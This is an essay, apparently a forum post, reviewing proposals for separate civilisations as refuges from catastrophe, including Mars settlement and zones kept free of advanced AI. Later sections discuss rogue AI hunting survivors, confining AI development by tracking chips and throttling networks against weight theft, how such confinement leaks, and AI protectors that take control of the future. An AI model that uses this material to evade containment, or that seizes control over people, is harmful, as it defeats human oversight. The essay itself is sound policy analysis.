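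- If the catastrophe happens outside the city, the city will probably survive.
- If it happens inside the city, the rest of the world will probably survive.

Refuges such as Jebari's shelter mainly address the first requirement. A group of 150 people living underground is unlikely to start a global catastrophe, so it meets the second without special precautions. The second requirement is harder for a large, advanced society to meet. A city with laboratories that study dangerous viruses, for example, would have to stop infections from getting out as well as in.

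A city designed to survive a pandemic would strictly limit arrivals of people and goods. It would grow its own food and, instead of depending on tourism, earn its income from something like software, which it can sell without receiving visitors. A city designed to survive a nuclear war could have open borders, but it would need a way to produce food without sunlight during a nuclear winter, and good relations with other states so that none of them targeted it.

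Nuclear war fits the second half of the test badly. If a war that started in the city were severe enough to threaten humanity, there would be no reason to expect the outside world to survive. The author responds by defining the catastrophe as the loss of the basis of the food supply. If the city's sunless food system failed, farms elsewhere would carry on. Under this definition the test works for famine but doesn't cover war, so the city would still need another way to avoid starting one.

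The designs in this exercise differ a great deal, and few involve space. Some overlap, since food grown without sunlight would also help after an asteroid strike or a supervolcanic eruption. Sealed artificial ecosystems often come up in these discussions, but their use is limited because most of them need sunlight too. One commenter replied that they could still help against some engineered diseases.

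Humanity can survive a series of disasters even if a different part of it survives each one, as long as people can resettle the lost areas in between. No single city therefore has to withstand every disaster. The paper suggests that many ordinary cities might each spend a little on becoming a haven from one kind of catastrophe. Some of their methods would fail, but many cheap attempts might do better than one expensive base. People also already want to live in existing cities, whereas hardly anyone would move to a sealed settlement in Antarctica for the sake of the species.

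Another commenter pointed out a weakness in designing for one danger at a time, which is that nobody can design a city for a danger they haven't imagined. Ord estimates that unforeseen disasters from human causes are about as likely as engineered pandemics to end humanity's prospects this century. A city that is separate in general, with its own food, government and industry, might happen to be safer from some of them.

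A settlement on Mars would fail the first half of the test as long as it needed supplies from Earth, because a catastrophe that ended the supplies would kill the settlers too. The post also cites Ord's point that a self-sufficient settlement in Antarctica might reduce the risk by a similar amount for much less money. It reports finding no study that estimated how much any particular Mars plan would reduce the risk, or at what cost.

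### Which dangers separation reduces

The author expects separation to help at least somewhat against asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, natural and engineered pandemics, reckless attempts to engineer the climate, and long-lasting totalitarian rule. A totalitarian government that controlled every society would be hard to escape, but a society that remained free could outlast the regime or help people leave it.

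According to the post, separate civilisations would offer little protection against exploding stars, some physics experiments that go wrong, or vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light. These would strike neighbouring planets together. The post also lists unaligned AI, meaning an AI system whose goals conflict with human survival, because it might look for survivors, which also limits the protection refuges can offer. It could reach them through whatever connected the societies.

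The author looked for ways to separate people from such an AI and found only two, both unpromising. One is to send a small colony away from Earth at very high speed. It might then be out of reach, like the Voyager probes, which were launched in 1977 and are now too far away and moving too fast for present spacecraft to catch. But nobody can predict how much faster later engines will be, and a laser beam would overtake any ship. Anything that could travel at close to the speed of light could eventually catch every slower colony that had left earlier.

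The other is to hide, perhaps in a craft disguised as an asteroid. Small, dark objects are hard to spot, because astronomers needed twenty years and $70 million to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Sandberg thinks hiding an unpowered object may be feasible, especially for people who know where the searchers are, but hiding a ship while it accelerates would be difficult or impossible.

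Even if the colonists escaped a rogue AI, they could not resettle Earth while the AI was there. *Security Among The Stars* also lists rogue AI among the dangers that settling other planets would not affect, and supervolcanoes among those it would reduce immediately.

People who think AI is the largest danger will expect less from separation than people who worry most about asteroids or nuclear war. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settling space would make extinction unlikely enough to secure a very long future. Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that humans, like other species, seem more likely to survive if they are spread widely. Both could be right, since spreading out can lower the risk of extinction without lowering it enough to secure a very long future.

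### Haqq-Misra's plan for an independent Mars

The most detailed proposal for a second civilisation, *The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars* (Haqq-Misra, 2014), was designed to change human values rather than to prevent extinction. Haqq-Misra argues that humanity already knows how to solve problems such as climate change but lacks the values to act on that knowledge. Some experiences change what people want in ways they could not have predicted. In his example, a rich young man discovers on a canoe trip that he prefers nature to his possessions. A separate civilisation on Mars could change humanity's values in a similar way by trying forms of government and economic life that nobody on Earth would attempt.

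If Mars became an extension of existing countries and companies, Haqq-Misra thinks, this opportunity would be lost. He therefore proposes five rules, which governments should adopt before the first people arrive:

- **Citizenship.** Anyone who moves to Mars permanently gives up all citizenships on Earth and becomes a Martian. Martians may not represent any group on Earth or acquire wealth there.
- **Trade and interference.** Governments, companies and individuals on Earth may not trade with Mars or interfere in its politics, economy or culture.
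- **Research.** Scientists from Earth may explore Mars if they do not disturb its development. The planets may share information only for scientific or educational purposes.
- **Land.** Martians alone decide how to use land on Mars, and nobody from Earth may own any.
- **Technology.** Equipment that arrives from Earth belongs to Mars for good, and Earth may not demand any resources in return.

In Haqq-Misra's example, a SpaceX crew lands first. Its members stop being employees and citizens of Earth, and the company loses control of its equipment. When a Chinese crew arrives later, the two groups must agree between themselves who uses which land. Earth may send help but cannot ask for payment. Haqq-Misra would apply the rules from the start because he thinks Earth's interests would be very hard to remove once established on Mars.

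*A Model for Economic Freedom on Mars* (Haqq-Misra, 2024) sets out slightly stricter rules. Visiting scientists would need permission from the Martian state and would have to include Martian colleagues. Martians could have their own currencies but could not exchange them for most of Earth's. Tourists could pay for services with goods.

The plan has clear strengths as a safeguard. A settlement without customers or creditors on Earth would not go bankrupt when Earth's economy failed, and the ban on trade would push it to make its own necessities. But the rules do more to separate the planets' property and governments than to stop dangers spreading between them. Tourists may carry infections whether they pay in money or machine parts, and shared research could include the design of a virus or an AI system. The plan also has no rule about weapons and no arrangement for either planet to resettle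 the other.

The trade ban would also slow the growth that could make Mars self-sufficient. Haqq-Misra calls the plan idealistic and thinks it much more likely that the two planets will share an economy, perhaps separating later. He accepts that a shared economy might develop Mars further, because Earth's economy would be so much stronger. Under his rules, someone would have to pay for a settlement that could never repay them, which he says would take a benefactor with long-term altruistic aims.

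The plan is also legally awkward. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory on Mars, and Haqq-Misra considers his plan consistent with it. But the treaty leaves each country with jurisdiction over the objects and people it sends into space, and makes it responsible for supervising its private companies there. Governments would have to give up these powers willingly. A ban on unauthorised trips might be fairly easy to enforce, since launching a rocket to Mars takes the kind of large, visible infrastructure that has helped bans on other technologies work.

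### Deudney's warning

In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that settling other worlds would make humanity less safe. He expects distant settlements to seek independence, leaving no government over both them and Earth to keep the peace. This is what Schmookler called anarchy, on a larger scale. Low gravity and deliberate genetic changes might eventually turn the settlers into different species, and Deudney thinks this would weaken whatever sympathy still restrained them.

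People would also have greater means of destruction. A society able to deflect asteroids away from Earth could also direct one towards it, and people who mined asteroids would learn how to move them. A settlement beyond the control of Earth's governments might develop a dangerous technology that they had agreed to ban. Deudney concludes that humanity should give up settling space, at least for a very long time, and use space to protect Earth, such as by monitoring the environment and verifying arms control.

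In *Can a Referendum Solve Problems of Shared Sovereignty on Mars?*, Zhu and Haqq-Misra (2025) also expect rivalry. They apply balance-of-power theory, which holds that states act together to stop any one of them from becoming dominant. Countries on Earth would first compete for bases and privileged trade on Mars. As Mars became self-sufficient, they might see it as a threat and form a coalition against it, or use sanctions to limit its technology and armed forces. Mars would then have a reason to look for allies. A single dominant power on Earth might keep order for a time, but settlers could come to resent it as colonies have resented empires.

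Distance offers some protection against invasion. Zhu and Haqq-Misra note that an army would have to wait until the planets were well placed, so a government trying to stop a rebellion would be more likely to impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks or disable satellites. They also consider an early rebellion extremely unlikely, because the settlement would be so fragile. Mars also has little worth invading for. But these are better arguments against the risk of conquest than against Deudney's main fear, because a frightened government might want to destroy a rival without occupying it, and could attack with an asteroid or a computer virus instead of an army.

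Haqq-Misra's ban on trade would remove one cause of conflict, because Earth could not exploit Martian mines and Martians could not fall into debt. But it might also remove a reason for peace. On the Biobío frontier, trade in livestock and salt gave both Spain and the Mapuche something to lose from war. Two planets that exchanged only scientific papers would have less to lose from war and would know less about each other's intentions.

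Another reply is to agree on the rules early. Sandberg thinks settlers should set shared standards before they spread out, because agreement becomes much harder once they are far apart. Zhu and Haqq-Misra recommend deciding in advance when a vote for independence would count. They contrast Canada with Spain. Canada let Quebec vote on sovereignty twice and later passed a law on the terms for any separation, while Spain sent police to stop Catalonia's vote in 2017. Canada remained united, and Quebec kept considerable self-government.

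One proposal is that Mars should at first be semi-sovereign, somewhat like Scotland within the United Kingdom. The country that founded a settlement would keep control of defence and treaties but hand over other powers in stages. For example, a settlement might gain the right to change its taxes after running its oxygen system reliably for ten years.

This should make war less likely, but it also makes the settlement less useful as a safeguard. A settlement that relies on a country on Earth for its defence is more likely to be drawn into that country's wars, and would be in trouble if the country collapsed. Full independence offers better protection against Earth's disasters but gives people on Earth more reason to see Mars as a rival. Semi-sovereignty seems the better choice while Mars still depends on supplies from Earth, because the settlement could not survive alone. The aims of preventing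 war and providing a safeguard will seriously conflict only once Mars can support itself.

Suppose Earth has a 10 percent chance of destruction in a century, and a self-sufficient Mars has an independent 10 percent chance. Without war between them, the chance of losing both is 1 percent. Settling Mars then improves humanity's chances of survival only if it adds less than about a 9 percent chance of a war that destroys both planets. If each planet's own risk were 1 percent, the limit would be just under 1 percent. Deudney's warning is therefore strongest for people who think Earth is already fairly safe.

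The calculation counts any outcome with survivors as a success, including a war that kills everyone on Earth and leaves a few thousand people on Mars. The eight billion people on Earth could reasonably refuse that bargain, even if it made the species more likely to survive.

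## Proposals for places kept free of advanced AI

Distance alone would give people on Mars little protection from a hostile AI that could come after them. Several writers instead propose deliberately keeping a place free of advanced AI while others go on developing it. Most are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, or with superintelligence, which would far exceed people at all of it.

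### Four proposals

The largest proposal is in *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, a note on the online forum LessWrong. ("Fooming" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself until it far outstrips people.) The author asks anyone who starts such a process to ensure that everyone now alive can choose to live without AGI. Those who chose this would wake up on a planet as much like pre-AGI Earth as possible, in a galaxy with a permanent ban on AGI. The only kind of AI there would do nothing but enforce the ban. Nothing from the rest of the universe could affect the galaxy, and its people probably could not observe what happened elsewhere. Nobody would step in if they set up a fascist state or were about to wipe themselves out with an engineered germ.

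The author does not expect this to happen, estimates a less than 1 percent chance that every living person will end up with even a modest share of the universe's resources, and would rather ban AI altogether. The proposal is mainly a test for people who would trust an AI to improve itself, because they have to believe that the AI would keep one difficult promise for trillions of years.

*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes walling off the Earth or the Solar System as a guaranteed home for humans. If AI turns out to be safe, people may have to decide whether to fill the universe with biological humans or with something stranger, such as digital minds. The post argues that people cannot think clearly about this while some of the answers would mean their own replacement. A guaranteed home would remove that fear, and it would take up only one star system out of perhaps 10²⁴. But it would work only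 if people believed the guarantee, because anyone who suspected that a later majority would take the Earth back would still feel threatened while deciding.

The third proposal is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, recommends but does not predict. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, the world has three kinds of territory by 2036. Industrial zones hold mines and robot factories and hardly any people. "Arcologies" are tall complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature. The other 99 percent of the world becomes historic and nature preserves, where Paris and New York look much as they did in 2025. These preserves keep out robot factories but not AI, which the plan makes available to everyone.

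*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* asks how this could come about, since nature reserves now cover only about 18 percent of the world. If people drift away because the work has moved elsewhere, buildings will decay and paths will grow over. If governments plan the change, somebody has to decide whose neighbourhood becomes a factory and what to do about residents who refuse to move. A market might preserve only the richest districts. One commenter replied that zoning already preserves most inhabited places, at least compared with the speed of building in the new zones. This is a good answer for Paris, which could be preserved without moving its residents out. But the scenario puts its arcologies where zoning will not block them, and a government that wanted more building could loosen the rules elsewhere too.

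The most modest proposal is The Conversation's 2023 article *It's time for us to talk about creating AI-free spaces*. It calls for "AI-free sanctuaries" inside ordinary countries, where AI would be strictly regulated but not completely banned. People could opt out of AI in areas such as health or education without losing money or status, and could insist that a human make the final decision about them.

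| Proposal | Who enforces the boundary | What may cross it | Whether residents may leave | Children born inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-free galaxy | An AI with no other role | Nothing from outside | No rule, and distance might make it impossible | No rule; the choice belongs to people alive now |
| Sanctuary on Earth or in the Solar System | Not stated | Not stated, except that only humans may live there | No rule | No rule; the promise covers people alive now |
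| *AI 2040* preserves | Governments, largely through zoning | Tourists, goods and AI services, but not robot industry | Apparently yes; the dispute is over who may stay | Presumably ordinary citizens |
| AI-free sanctuaries | Public authorities | AI that meets stricter rules | Yes, since each person decides how long to opt out | Authorities may limit their exposure to AI |

### Children who did not choose

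The first settlers of an AGI-free galaxy would choose to live there, and under the proposal AI would have no influence on their choice. Their children would be born there without having chosen it. A teenager who wanted to leave might have nowhere to go, whereas an Amish teenager can find a different life a few miles away. Children there could also die of diseases that people elsewhere had learned to cure.

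Some variants in the note would help. A 100-year ban, unlike a permanent one, would let the settlers' grandchildren or great-grandchildren reconsider. Residents might also be able to jointly ask the enforcing AI for new services. These could include a way to leave, although one person who wanted to leave might need everyone else's agreement. In another variant, each settler becomes two copies, one of whom stays in the world with AI. The settlers would then give up less, but this would not help children born afterwards.

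A right to leave need not break the isolation if people who left could not come back, since no germs, machines or ideas would then enter with them. A walled-off Earth could offer this right, but it would be harder to offer in the galaxy. The note suggests choosing one so far away that the expansion of the universe hides everything else from it, so people there could probably never reach anyone outside.

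### Sheltering people who abstain

All these proposals shelter people who live without AI, or at least without its heaviest industry, and leave others free to develop it. *AI 2040* also uses a second design, which confines the developers. Under the two-way test for a safe city, a shelter has to survive a catastrophe that starts outside it, and a place that confines developers has to contain one that starts inside.

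A place kept free of advanced AI does not limit what outsiders can build, and its residents have given up the means of matching them. Someone else therefore has to guard the boundary, and that protector must be stronger than anyone who might want to cross it. India can keep trawlers away from North Sentinel because its coast guard is stronger than any trawler, but the same regulation would be useless against a hostile navy stronger than India's own. If the outsiders' AI keeps improving, the protector has to improve at least as fast, so the residents would come to depend on some of the most advanced AI in existence for their protection.

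The galaxy note accepts a version of this. Its enforcing AI would have to stay ahead of the residents forever, because one of them might otherwise build an AGI in secret. The enforcing AI would also have to interpret the ban. If people slowly added computer parts to their brains, for example, it would have to decide when the parts were doing so much of the thinking that they counted as AGI.

Extreme distance could eventually replace the guard on the outer boundary. But the settlers might have to spend a very long time in frozen sleep before the expansion of the universe isolated their galaxy, and someone would have to protect both them and the galaxy until then. A shelter on Earth could never be isolated in this way. It would share its air, oceans and climate with everyone else, so its protector would have to restrict distant factories as well as keep out invaders.

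The protection must also be extremely reliable if it is to last. If the protector has a one in a thousand chance each year of failing or changing its mind, the shelter has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, but only a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years.

### Confining people who develop

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text of *AI 2040*, explains its main plan in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each country could inspect. The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Companies would still train AI in these data centres, but only up to a limit that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those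 systems to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

Guards would search people entering and leaving for storage devices. Network connections would be so slow that copying an AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would take decades. AI-driven industry would stay in special zones that all the countries could monitor.

These measures work better for machines than for knowledge. Suppose a model's weights fill 10 terabytes and the connection is so slow that copying them would take twenty years. That connection can still carry about 16 kilobytes a second. A 10,000-word description of a better way to train AI fills about 60 kilobytes, so it could leave the building in about four seconds. A researcher could also memorize the main idea and leave with it.

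In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make the guarded data centres irrelevant. The critic wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge, like those for spreading nuclear secrets. A member of the project answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was, but was open to stricter rules if there were enough political support. The plan does try to slow the search for better methods. Another commenter thought that about 90 percent of progress on such methods depends on large amounts of computing power, in which case controlling chips would slow that progress too.

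If American and Chinese officials kept a dangerous method secret between them, either government could still use it in a hidden project. Each would have to trust the other not to, and the inspections were supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

A single leak can ruin confinement because anyone who receives a copied model or method can copy it again, whereas a stolen machine is in only one place. If the leak led to a hostile AI that could spread through computer networks, no zone would contain the danger. The preserves would then need the same strong protector as any other shelter.

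Alexander expects the confinement to hold for decades at most. He notes that arms-control treaties lapse, as New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, did in 2026. The hidden 1.5 percent of chips could produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and methods also improve, until a university's computers can do what once took a city-sized data centre. Under the plan, people therefore use the delay to develop AI systems they can trust, and around 2040 they give those systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. From then on, people in the preserves would live under an AI protector, as in the first design.

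### When a ban holds

Sandberg gives three conditions for a successful ban: visible infrastructure, little demand and a single authority. AI comes closest to meeting the first. Governments failed to keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret, but they could restrict the materials and key components. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. A finished model is more like the encryption software whose export the United States tried to control in the 1990s, an effort that largely failed because people could easily copy code and send it abroad. A limit on training new models is therefore much easier to enforce than a limit on using existing ones.

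Of the conditions for a lasting ban, low demand is the hardest for AI to meet. Bans on human reproductive cloning have held mainly because few people want it, while recreational drugs remain widespread after decades of policing. Sandberg thinks that AI is far too desirable to give up and that making it safe is a more plausible aim than abandoning it.

A ban on superintelligence alone might meet less resistance. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it, but welcomes AI tools that people can control. Plan A likewise promises rapid growth and new cures from the systems it allows. Patients who could get a cancer drug from a permitted AI would have little reason to want superintelligence, but a government that expected it to give them power over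 their rivals would still have reason to want it.

No single authority governs AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Even if Congress passed the bill, it could not by itself stop a laboratory in China. Plan A would create something closer to one authority by having the two leading countries inspect each other. There is some precedent in the chemical weapons treaty, which an international organisation enforces fairly effectively. The ban on biological weapons has no such enforcement, and Sandberg thinks the risk from these weapons may be growing.

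The same conditions apply to a town or small country that wants to exclude AI only from its own territory. As the single authority there, it can easily refuse a data centre, but a service that arrives by telephone is harder to refuse, as the Amish have found with chatbots. Demand for a restricted technology can also return. The Conversation's article reports that about a dozen American cities restricted police use of facial recognition between 2019 and 2021, but that many cities began to back away from such restrictions in 2022 as people came to believe crime was rising.

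"None of the bans have been watertight", Sandberg concludes, and how much this matters depends on the technology. If one laboratory secretly cloned a child, the ban on cloning would still have prevented thousands of other cases, but one uncontrolled superintelligence might defeat the purpose of an AI ban. Sandberg also describes the "unilateralist's curse": when any one of many groups can take a harmful step alone, the chance that at least one misjudges it and goes ahead rises with the number of groups. If 100 groups could build such an AI, and each independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 63 percent. But Sandberg finds that bans affect research and business more than the technology itself, because most researchers and companies want to stay within the law. Even an imperfect ban could therefore delay superintelligence for years.

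### Living at a protector's pleasure

The main objection to sheltering people is that they would depend on their protector's goodwill. A protector strong enough to keep everyone else out could also close the shelter, change its rules or decide how many children people may have. *Living with AGI*, a discussion on the EA Forum, describes an AI that keeps people in an "Eden" without suffering or conflict, and considers whether controlling reproduction there would be more stable than suppressing the urge to have children. People in this Eden would also lose much of their agency and have little left to strive for. The galaxy note tries to prevent such management by forbidding its AI to do anything except enforce the ban, but nobody in the galaxy could make the AI obey that limit.

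Defenders can point out that a shelter would take few of an advanced civilisation's resources. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that used all the rest would give up very little. This helps only if the protector cares at least slightly about people, because an AI that did not care at all would have no reason to leave them even that much. A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* suggests an intermediate case, an AI just kind enough to let humanity live while keeping control of the future for itself.

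The best reply to the objection is that many small peoples and communities already depend on a stronger power's restraint. The Sentinelese could not stop the Indian navy, the Amish could not stop the American army, and many small countries are in the same position with powerful neighbours. Few people would say the Amish therefore have no life of their own, so dependence alone is not a good reason to reject a shelter.

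But the Amish and the Sentinelese have some safeguards that people under an AI might lack. People in the United States and India disagree with one another, so a threatened community may find allies in a court, a newspaper or another political party. When the Amish lost in the Supreme Court over Social Security, they could still turn to Congress. A single AI stronger than every other power would leave nobody to appeal to. Several protectors that watched one another might be safer, and Plan A has AI systems from different companies and countries monitor each other. A small community might then benefit from their rivalry, as Thailand did between two empires, unless the protectors agreed to divide its land or went to war over it.
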